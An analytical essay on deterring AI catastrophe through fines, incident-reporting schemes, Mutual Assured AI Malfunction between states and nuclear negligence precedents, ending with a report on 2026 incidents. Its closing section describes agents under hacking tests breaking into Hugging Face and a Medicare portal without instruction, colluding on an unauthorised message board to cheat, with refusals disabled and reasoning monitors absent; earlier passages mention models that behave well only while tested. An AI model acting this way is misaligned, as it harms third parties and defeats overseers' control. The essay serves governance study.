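Drunk drivers are in much the same position as the overconfident developer. They don't intend to crash, most expect to get home safely, and they could die in a crash themselves. Fear of a crash isn't enough to make them careful, so most countries make it an offence to drive with more than a certain amount of alcohol in the blood, whether or not the driver hits anything.

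Police enforce the limit partly through checkpoints, where they stop drivers and test some or all of them for alcohol. In 2009 Alena Erke, Charles Goldenbeld and Truls Vaa combined 40 studies and estimated that checkpoints reduce crashes involving alcohol by at least 17%. A 2014 review by Gwen Bergen and colleagues looked only at publicised checkpoint programmes. In the ten evaluations that measured deaths in crashes involving alcohol, the median reduction was 8.9%, and the middle half of the results ran from 3.5% to 16.5%.

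Most of these studies compare places or periods with and without checkpoints, so other changes may explain part of the difference. For instance, police may set up checkpoints after an unusually bad year, and crashes would probably have fallen anyway. Checkpoints also take some drunk drivers off the road, which is prevention rather than deterrence. Still, most drivers don't meet a checkpoint on a given night, and a programme can work mainly by making them think they might.

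Benjamin Hansen's 2015 study *Punishment and Deterrence* has a stronger design. It uses records of drivers whom police tested in Washington State, where the legal limit is 0.08% alcohol and penalties increase again at 0.15%. Nobody can control their blood alcohol precisely enough to land just below a threshold, so drivers just above and just below it are nearly identical apart from the punishment, and a difference in how often they reoffend is probably due to the punishment. Drivers just above the legal limit were up to 2 percentage points (17%) less likely to be caught drink-driving again than those just below it. The harsher penalties at 0.15% reduced reoffending by another percentage point (9%).

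Hansen's results cover only drivers whom the police had already stopped, so they don't measure how far the law deters people who have never been stopped. That effect matters more for AI, because a laboratory's first offence could cause the disaster. Licence suspensions may also have kept some drivers off the road, although Hansen attributes most of the effect he found to deterrence.

The second threshold is evidence that harsher punishment can work. This need not conflict with Daniel Nagin's 2013 review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, which found that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin's scepticism is mainly about making long prison sentences even longer. Drink-driving penalties are mild by comparison, so increasing them could make more difference. Nagin also stresses that the evidence on certainty concerns the chance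 of being caught, not merely the chance that someone who is caught will go to prison.

Threats to punish dangerous conduct, whether or not it causes harm, can influence people who don't expect to cause any, but many people still drive drunk despite them. Cutting crashes that involve alcohol by 17%, or deaths in them by 9%, is a very good result for road safety, where each crash does limited harm, but would be a poor one if a single crash could kill everyone. Laboratories might respond better than drunk drivers because their judgment isn't impaired by alcohol, they have lawyers, and several people usually have to agree before they release anything. But they also face much more competitive pressure to take risks than a driver who wants to save money on a taxi.

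### Finding a breath test for AI

Police can use a blood-alcohol limit because blood alcohol tracks the risk of crashing. In the 1960s Robert Borkenstein and his team measured the alcohol in drivers who had crashed in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and in other drivers on the same roads. They could see how quickly the risk rose with alcohol because crashes were common and most of the people involved survived and could be counted.

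Nobody can check which precautions prevent unaligned AGI, since nobody has built one. A government can require tests for deception, limits on what a system can access, or outside review before release, and these are reasonable guesses about what makes a system safer. But if a capable system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a laboratory may pass every test while the risk stays high. Weil thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability could ensure safety.

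Inspectors also have to be able to detect violations, and they can't inspect a laboratory they don't know about. They could check fairly easily whether a known laboratory ran a required test, kept the records and waited for the results. They would find it harder to tell whether its staff ran the test well, because a dangerous-capability test can give a reassuring result if the researchers didn't try hard enough to make the model misbehave. If inspectors check only that a test took place, laboratories may run a lot of bad tests.

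The expected penalty must exceed the value of the time the laboratory would save by skipping tests. If three months of testing would cost it $100 million in delayed sales, and it has a 30% chance of being caught skipping them, the fine must be more than $333 million. The fine must be larger still if testing would also lose the laboratory its lead over a rival. Racing therefore also weakens threats to punish careless conduct, although a developer's confidence that its system is safe does not.

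### The penalties now in law

Several governments have begun to fine AI developers for their conduct, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine developers who break these rules intentionally or negligently.

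California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. The maximum fines in December 2026 are as follows.

| Law | Maximum fine | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
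| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |

The American fines are tiny. California's apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 18 hours' revenue for any company they cover. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in 26 minutes. Even if California were certain to catch a company that skipped a $100 million test, the company would come out $99 million ahead. Skipping the test would lose it money only if it received more than 100 fines of $1 million.

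The European maximum is much closer to what is needed because it grows with the company. It is about 11 days' revenue, or $600 million for the company with $20 billion in annual revenue. A 30% chance of paying that has an expected cost of $180 million. That would be enough to justify a $100 million test, but not if an early release would raise revenue by 10% for a single quarter, a gain of $500 million. Regulators also rarely start with the maximum fine.

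Besides fining a developer, the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw a model, which a company in a hurry may fear more than a fine. A company that skips three months of tests and then loses six months of sales has gained nothing by rushing. Customers and investors may also punish it. California's law could help them do so, since it requires companies to publish their promises and lets the state fine companies that break them.

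However, a company can reduce its risk of being fined for breaking its own safety framework by promising less, since it decides much of what the framework says. The law is still useful because it makes it harder for a company to advertise a strict policy and quietly ignore it. But it does not set a common standard, and a laboratory that sincerely believes its system is safe will probably write a framework based on that belief.

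### A careful laboratory can still be wrong

Larger fines would not stop a laboratory that runs all the required tests from accidentally releasing an unaligned AGI. Suppose the required tests reduce the risk of disaster from 10% to 4%. Perfect enforcement would bring every laboratory's risk down to 4%, but larger fines would not lower it further, because the standard doesn't require anything that would remove the remaining risk.

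Shavell points out a related weakness of safety regulation. A company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm its work is still expected to cause, so it may do too much of that work. In the example, if ten law-abiding laboratories each release one system with a 4% risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 34%. A regulator could limit the number of releases or refuse permission altogether, but it would then be doing more than punishing carelessness.

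People can improve the standard if they learn where it fails. But they learn this mostly from the laboratories, and punishment gives the laboratories a reason not to disclose it.

### Punishing mistakes without hiding them

Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors Weil was answering, has since developed this objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the prospect of liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. If a company never looks for a flaw, it won't have emails about the flaw that could be used against it in court. According to a summary in The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to have the power to investigate the risks themselves.

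Fines can give laboratories an incentive to hide their mistakes. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its model escaped from a test environment for an hour and did no damage. If the laboratory reports the escape, it will pay a fine of 20. If it keeps quiet, it has a 10% chance of being caught and paying the same fine, so its expected fine is 2. To make reporting worthwhile, the government could raise the fine for concealment above 200 or stop fining laboratories for what they report.

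American aviation took the second route. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine or suspend him for it, even if it hears of the violation from somebody else. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents,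 deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

The exclusions keep the scheme from excusing carelessness. A similar rule for AI could protect a laboratory that ran a test honestly and reported an alarming result, while still punishing one that skipped the test or hid the result. It wouldn't protect someone who released an unaligned AGI on purpose and called it an accident, because the rule wouldn't cover actual disasters.

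But protected reporting would clash with Weil's proposal. He wants the largest damages in cases where a system did limited harm but could easily have done much more, and those are the cases accident investigators most want to hear about. The two could coexist if punitive damages applied only where victims had been hurt and were likely to sue, and protected reports covered incidents that harmed nobody. Even then, a laboratory might worry that its report about one incident would become evidence in a lawsuit about the next.

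Anonymity would also be harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so an anonymous report could have come from almost any of them. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and a useful description of how a model escaped might identify the company to anyone who knew its products. It might also reveal some of the company's methods to rivals. A reporting scheme could keep the details among a small group of investigators and send other laboratories only the warning, but those laboratories would then have to trust it without seeing the evidence.

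## Threats of sabotage between states

If the United States or China runs a careless AGI project, no other government can fine it for skipping safety tests, no court can punish it, and no inspector has the right to enter. States do have other ways of stopping each other. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that began an especially dangerous AI project could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This threat is conduct-based because the rivals would act against the project instead of waiting for a catastrophe.

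### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, expect states to threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anybody plans it. If a rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival could dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, the system could kill everyone else. Other governments would want to stop the project in either case, and they could try increasingly violent methods:

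1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Hackers or agents secretly spoil training runs or damage equipment.
3. The government attacks data centres with cyberweapons and doesn't hide that it is responsible.
4. It destroys data centres, or the power supplies they depend on, with missiles or drones.
5. It attacks, or threatens to attack, targets that have nothing to do with AI.

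Starting with the quieter methods gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile, as David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. The attackers may also not know how well these methods work until they try them.

The activity most likely to provoke an attack is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy, rather than assisting human researchers, and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) choose this red line because a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, and because it is a plausible way to lose control, since the AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja add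 that even a state's allies would have reason to worry about the loss of control.

The same red line covers both bids for dominance and accidents, so rivals don't have to determine or prove what the builder intended. A government that sincerely believes its system will be aligned can expect the same treatment as one planning a conquest, so no government gains by passing off a deliberate act as a mistake.

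However, MAIM doesn't distinguish much between careful and careless recursions. A careful one that succeeded would still threaten the builder's rivals, so they would want to stop it too. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state a reason to avoid recursion but little reason to run one more safely. A careless project in a country too weak to dominate anybody might also escape attention for a long time, if its neighbours mainly fear domination.

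Fear of falling behind a rival and fear of an accident can call for opposite responses. A reply defending MAIM, posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counts stealing a rival's trained model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would help a government that fears falling behind, but it would not prevent an accident, and it would leave two governments with the dangerous system instead of one.

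### What the threat does and what the sabotage does

A government that is certain its system is aligned will ignore warnings about a catastrophe, but it may still believe its rivals will attack its data centres. The threat of sabotage can therefore influence an overconfident government, just as the threat of a fine for skipping tests can influence an overconfident company.

Sabotage may still prevent a loss of control if the threat of it fails to deter the builder. If a recursion has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control, and sabotage would stop it 70% of the time, the risk falls to 3%, whatever the builder believed.

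Sabotage may only delay an AI project. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis notes that developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to wreck machinery, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips are harder to attack all at once because different organisations operate different kinds, and operators who notice an attack can switch off the power. In tabletop exercises Abecassis took part in, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both sides, but he had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development. He admits that this is a limited sample, and such exercises mostly reflect what the players and organisers assume.

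Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful about sabotage. They say that security at most laboratories is very lax, that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Defending against sabotage would take time and money that the builder would rather spend on research.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because MAIM's supporters hope only to delay the most dangerous projects for some years while states work out a more stable arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also think that deterrence could slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and eventually a developer could pass the present frontier without a big data centre. If that developer used the same methods, the 10% risk would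 return, so the value of the delay depends on how people use it.

Sabotage could also make an accident more likely. Oscar Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China might plant malicious code in American training runs, or claim to have done so, to make the United States distrust its own models. That might keep the models out of military use. But if the United States failed to notice the code, it could deploy the corrupted models.

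Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower version of the problem. States under mutual threat may want AI systems that can police and overpower their rivals, and training them to do that may make them more likely to seek power. But a delay also gives researchers more time to work on alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell which effect would be larger, and they note that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

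### Giving up the project or losing it

The main objection to MAIM is that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its AI project, because it loses the project whether it stops or is sabotaged. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation made this objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, writing that stopping has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja).

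Whether it should try depends on what it may do instead. A state complies with the threat when

W > (1 − s) × V − K

where W is the value of whatever its rivals still allow, s is the chance that sabotage would work, V is the value of success and K is the cost of trying.

If success is worth 100 to the state, sabotage works 70% of the time and the state loses 10 by trying, then trying is worth 30 minus 10, or 20. If the rivals demand that the state give up advanced AI altogether, complying is worth nothing (W = 0), so it tries. They could deter it only if sabotage worked more than 90% of the time. But if they allow it a slower path worth 40, in which people remain in charge of the research, it complies, and sabotage has to work only 50% of the time to deter it.

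The RAND objection is therefore strong against a demand to stop everything but much weaker against a demand to avoid one dangerous method. Hendrycks and Khoja respond along these lines, proposing to tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky activities such as recursion, which would encourage even a determined rival to choose safer ones.

They add that a state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. But the spending might pay off. If another 15 spent on defences cut the chance of successful sabotage from 70% to 40%, going ahead would be worth 35 instead of 20, still slightly less than the slower path.

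The slower path is also worth less to each side if it can't trust the other to take it. If a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival will secretly race ahead and make the government's careful work worthless, the expected value of that work falls from 40 to 20, the same as the value of racing. The threat of sabotage therefore has to restrain both sides, and each has to believe that it restrains the other.

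Threats of sabotage would help most if governments came to see racing as dangerous for the winner too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example in which two states each get a payoff of 5 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They put little weight on the exact numbers. With these payoffs, a state would race only to protect itself from a rival it didn't trust. Being able to sabotage a rival that started racing might make it feel safe enough to hold back.

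Rivals could instead make failure worse by threatening wider hostilities. If a state whose project is sabotaged also suffers another 30 in damage, trying is worth −1, and even a state that is allowed nothing gives up. The MIRI essay concludes that MAIM would probably need this kind of punishment, since sabotage alone may only delay a project, but warns that it would make an uncontrolled war much more likely. Cautious leaders might be deterred without it, because they could be unwilling to accept a 70% chance of losing an enormous investment even if the average result favoured trying. Frightened leaders might try at much worse odds.

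### Red lines that nobody can see

For a red line to work, a state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to tell when it has crossed. Abecassis doubts that a red line against recursion would meet either condition. He thinks a recursion could plausibly move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. A government that waited until the system was already improving itself would have very little margin for error.

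Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If those projections are too optimistic, they say, inspections could help states commit to an earlier red line. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because states are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. They could threaten something easier to find, such as a rival's ordinary data centres or its other industries, but the rival would have good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail.

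A slow recursion may start without anyone noticing, because AI systems take over research gradually and each step looks much like the last. Wildeford and Delaney, like Abecassis, call this "salami slicing". A state could do it on purpose to avoid provoking an attack, but a laboratory could also do it unintentionally, for example if its staff approved one more automated experiment each week without ever deciding to begin a recursion.

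Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect what people do. But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, and it may not know when its laboratories have crossed into recursion. "Reasonable" is also a workable standard partly because courts have applied it to many cases and both sides have to accept the ruling. With a red line on AI, the rival threatening sabotage would decide for itself whether the line had been crossed.

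Abecassis would prefer a red line that is much easier to observe, such as one against manufacturing advanced chips or gathering very large numbers of them in data centres. But such a line would be harder to comply with, because it forbids more. If the state in the example were allowed only 10 instead of 40, sabotage would have to work 80% of the time, rather than 50%, to deter it. Rivals could make up some of the difference by sharing the benefits of safer AI, an idea Abecassis suggests researching.

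### Whether anyone would dare

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who did it. Enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back, and the return strike will almost certainly succeed. The weapons don't launch themselves. Everyone understands this in advance. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI sabotage has none of these features in the same way. Among other things, AI development may be hidden, attacks may be hard to trace, and few officials have heard of MAIM.

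Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. MAIM is a plan to disrupt a project before it is finished, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state doesn't need to be able to survive an attack to sabotage an unfinished project, and the fear of sabotage may deter a builder who can't tell which rival would be responsible.

That is a good answer about surviving a first strike, but only a partial one about tracing attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the early, milder attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. If secret sabotage makes a training run fail, its developers may blame a bug and start it again, having learned nothing about the red line. Secrecy reduces the danger of war and may help prevent an accident, but it makes the sabotage less useful as a warning.

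A more serious difficulty is that the saboteur can also be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. This is much the same threat that Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague red lines work. If it protects the American power grid, it may also protect American data centres. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and if American leaders expect this, they will not take the threat of sabotage seriously.

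Threats of sabotage are even less credible when the danger is that a rival will create unaligned AGI by accident. A government that is certain it will be defeated may take desperate risks, but one that sees a 10% chance of its rival's project ending in disaster has to weigh that against the chance that its own attack starts a war. It may prefer to hope the project goes well.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks that a state might finish its superintelligence before it is attacked and use it to block the attack. The first point matters less if a few data centres hold most of the computing power needed for recursive self-improvement, since the attacker wouldn't have to hit every target.

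Delaney has estimated the chance that MAIM would work, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the builder. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. They are one person's guesses, and the events are so unusual that there is little to check them against. Although Delaney is a critic of MAIM, his estimate doesn't dismiss it, but the chance is too low to rely on MAIM alone.

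### Mistaking careful projects for reckless ones

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on states seeing far more of each other's work than they can. The article, published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new design for AI models and not act until it was too late.

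Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but watching them doesn't show how good a rival's algorithms are. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials by releasing R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. A rival may also spread its work over many laboratories and sites. Governments might plant false information to make their progress look slower than it is. A spy sent into a laboratory to check on its progress can also steal its secrets.

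Even fairly good monitors would make a lot of mistakes if reckless projects were rare. Imagine 1,000 projects, of which 5%, or 50, are reckless. The monitors flag 80% of the reckless ones and 10% of the careful ones. That gives 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so only about 30% of the flagged projects are reckless. A government that attacked every flagged project would attack more than twice as many careful projects as reckless ones. (There are nowhere near 1,000 such projects, but the same percentages apply to the chance that any one flagged project is reckless.)

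These mistakes also reduce the reward for being careful. In the earlier example, the slower path was worth 40 and racing was worth 20, assuming that rivals would always notice a race and never attack a careful project. Suppose they instead attack only the projects their monitors flag. A racing state has an 80% chance of being flagged, and sabotage then works 70% of the time, so it loses its project 56% of the time and racing is worth 44 minus 10, or 34. A careful state has a 10% chance of being flagged, so it loses its project 7% of the time and its path is worth 37.2. The advantage of being careful falls from 20 to 3.2. If the monitors flagged a quarter of careful projects, racing would be worth more.

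A government could require a second opinion before attacking. Suppose a second set of monitors had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently. If the government attacked only projects that both sets flagged, about 77% of its targets would be reckless, but it would now attack only 64% of the reckless projects. Racing would then be worth about 45, more than the slower path, so a state that had been careful would start to race. The second check would protect careful projects from mistaken attacks but weaken the threat that kept them careful. More accurate monitoring would solve both problems.

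Waiting for proof also takes time. Arnold fears that a government might feel it had to strike first if it thought its rival was about to strike, and that each side would know the other was thinking this.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a war, but they say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM, unlike an uncontrolled race, includes talks about red lines and inspections that could reduce the danger. This comparison is fair if states would attack each other's projects even without MAIM, but it is less persuasive if they wouldn't, because MAIM would then have to manage a danger it had introduced. Arnold also notes that one of the inspection methods Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for, AI-assisted verification, doesn't exist yet.

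Weaker security would also make the projects more visible to rivals. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, since rivals could then neither watch them nor attack them secretly. But if Chinese intelligence can steal a model, others may be able to steal it too, including people whom no threat would deter.

### States that let nuclear material leak

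Threatening a government over its carelessness has a precedent. After the attacks of September 2001, American strategists worried that terrorists might get a nuclear bomb. Litwak explains in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that they looked to governments because the bomb, or the material in it, would have to come from a state.

The Tobin Project's *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* says a state is very unlikely to give terrorists nuclear material on purpose, because investigators might trace it and the retaliation could destroy the regime. Theft is more likely. The doubt about whether deterrence can prevent the accidental creation of unaligned AGI is much the same, since the threat of retaliation restrains deliberate acts but not carelessness.

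In *Beyond Crises*, Bunn counts about 18 confirmed cases of stolen or lost plutonium or highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2007. Three were accidental losses and 15 were thefts or smuggling, though five of those involved less than a gram.

Gallucci (2006), in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, proposed "expanded deterrence", in which the United States would threaten to retaliate against states that leaked nuclear weapons or materials to terrorists, whether deliberately or inadvertently. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) calls a similar idea a "negligence doctrine". If terrorists exploded a bomb and the United States could tell which state the material came from, it would retaliate against that state for failing to secure the material. A proposal from the Hoover Institution would cover governments guilty of "gross negligence", which suggests that some security failures would not qualify.

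Levi (2008) is more cautious in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*. Levi distinguishes between transfers authorised by a government and breaches of its security, and asks how to encourage states to guard against breaches. According to a summary by the Council on Foreign Relations, which published the report, it warns that threats made "incautiously and indiscriminately" could undermine nuclear security.

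Threats of punishment can encourage concealment, as when laboratories hide their mistakes to avoid a fine. If admitting a theft might lead to an American attack, a government will be tempted to keep quiet, which gives the thieves more time. Terrorists who want to start a war could also exploit the threat by stealing material from a country they hate to provoke an American attack on it. Similarly, a third party could provoke sabotage under MAIM by making a careful AI project look like a recursion.

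The nuclear proposals are aimed at carelessness but punish it only after a bomb has gone off, so they share the weaknesses of other outcome-based threats. Under MAIM, states avoid these weaknesses by acting before a disaster, but they have to identify dangerous conduct without the evidence that a disaster would provide. Identifying dangerous conduct is also easier in the nuclear case, because inspectors know roughly what a secure storeroom looks like.

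A state that has written duties to other states may be easier to hold to account. Morgan argues in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* that a strong legal framework for nuclear security, if states implement it, could deter those who help terrorists more effectively. With an agreed standard, a careful government would also know what it had to do to avoid punishment. Sometimes no threat is needed. According to *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror*, removing and diluting enough Yugoslav uranium for one simple bomb cost about $7.5 million, most of it paid by a non-profit organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

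### Resilience in place of sabotage

Mazarr, who co-wrote the original objection to MAIM, has since proposed an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. These preparations would include better cybersecurity, protection for power and water supplies, and plans for working through a disruption. Each side would also disperse and defend its AI systems so that the other couldn't destroy them in a surprise attack.

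Mazarr thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. A system might be brilliant at programming long before it could win a war, and many discoveries would take years to turn into factories or weapons. There would then be no single moment at which one side had to strike or be conquered. He expects a growing series of separate dangers, some from people who misuse AI and some from systems that escape control. He admits that leaders might see things differently if a sudden threshold appeared.

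Other researchers at RAND have published related ideas. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against new military uses of AI. They aim to avoid disaster and keep options open however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

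*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are normal in complex technological systems. According to RAND's summary, a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it manages risk even modestly better.

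If governments believed this, it would take less to deter them from racing. Resilient rivals are harder to dominate, so winning the race might be worth 60 to a state instead of 100. Coming second would be less frightening, so the slower path might be worth 55 instead of 40. Racing would then be worth 60 minus 10, or 50, and the state would choose the slower path even without a threat of sabotage.

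Disaster planning works best for accidents that a country can survive. A well-protected power grid is valuable if an AI agent attacks it, and a country that recovers quickly can learn from the attack. But no amount of planning can be relied on against an unaligned AGI capable of killing everyone. If a foreign laboratory were about to release one by mistake, a government that had promised not to interfere could only try to persuade the laboratory to stop.

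Some kinds of resilience would also make such a release harder to prevent. When a country buries its data centres or spreads its AI research over many sites, it protects reckless projects as well as careful ones, and other states lose the chance to stop an accident that the builder doesn't think will happen. The rest of the RAND programme doesn't have this drawback, because a government can defend its hospitals, banks and power stations against AI systems while leaving its data centres within rivals' reach.

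## How developers and governments responded to the AI break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, they attacked another company, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Agents from other developers also got into outside systems that year. Because nobody intended these break-ins, they are some evidence on whether an unintended event still has somebody behind it whom others can find and influence.

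### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had set its agents a series of hacking problems, including many that none of its models had ever solved. Some agents looked for the answers by breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. From 11 to 13 July, they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were using an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat that week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

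Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did not know whose system it was. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or a model that anyone could download. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI first responded as a customer that might have been affected, asking Hugging Face on 17 July whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its attacker had used them. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental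 attack*, calls the two already-cancelled credentials his favourite detail.

Identifying the source of the attack took nine days from the start of the break-in and four from Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face might have identified it without help, since the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its records, but OpenAI's call settled the question. Nine days is quick by the standards of a court but slow compared with the attack, in which the agents took less than 13 hours to go from a first foothold to administrator control of several groups of servers.

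### Decisions that came before it

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so most public information about the preceding weeks comes from OpenAI.

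Those weeks matter most for deterrence because a threat might have changed the decisions made in them. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking tests, and they advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

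OpenAI also ran these tests without a tool it was already using elsewhere to monitor agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved the monitors with the incident in mind. The company had also switched off the safeguards that make its products refuse to hack, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That goal justifies removing the refusals, but it hardly justifies running the tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning.

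Human decisions contributed to the accident. Somebody decided to run the tests unmonitored, somebody advised against stopping them, and both could have chosen differently without knowing that an attack was coming. A threat to punish OpenAI for an AI catastrophe would probably have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff on call don't seem to have thought one was starting. A rule that any unauthorised internet access stops the run might have worked, because it wouldn't have depended on the staff recognising the danger.

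### The Medicare portal

The other major case began earlier and took much longer to come out. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing old incidents because of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, by emailing a publicly available address. About a week before that email, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI says that the agent saw no personal health records.

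Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned that it was better to tell them early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

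The Australian case is much more worrying for deterrence than the Hugging Face case, where the victim had caught the attack and was already investigating. In Australia, identifying OpenAI as the culprit depended on the company coming forward. If it had kept quiet, there would have been almost no chance of a penalty unless an employee talked.

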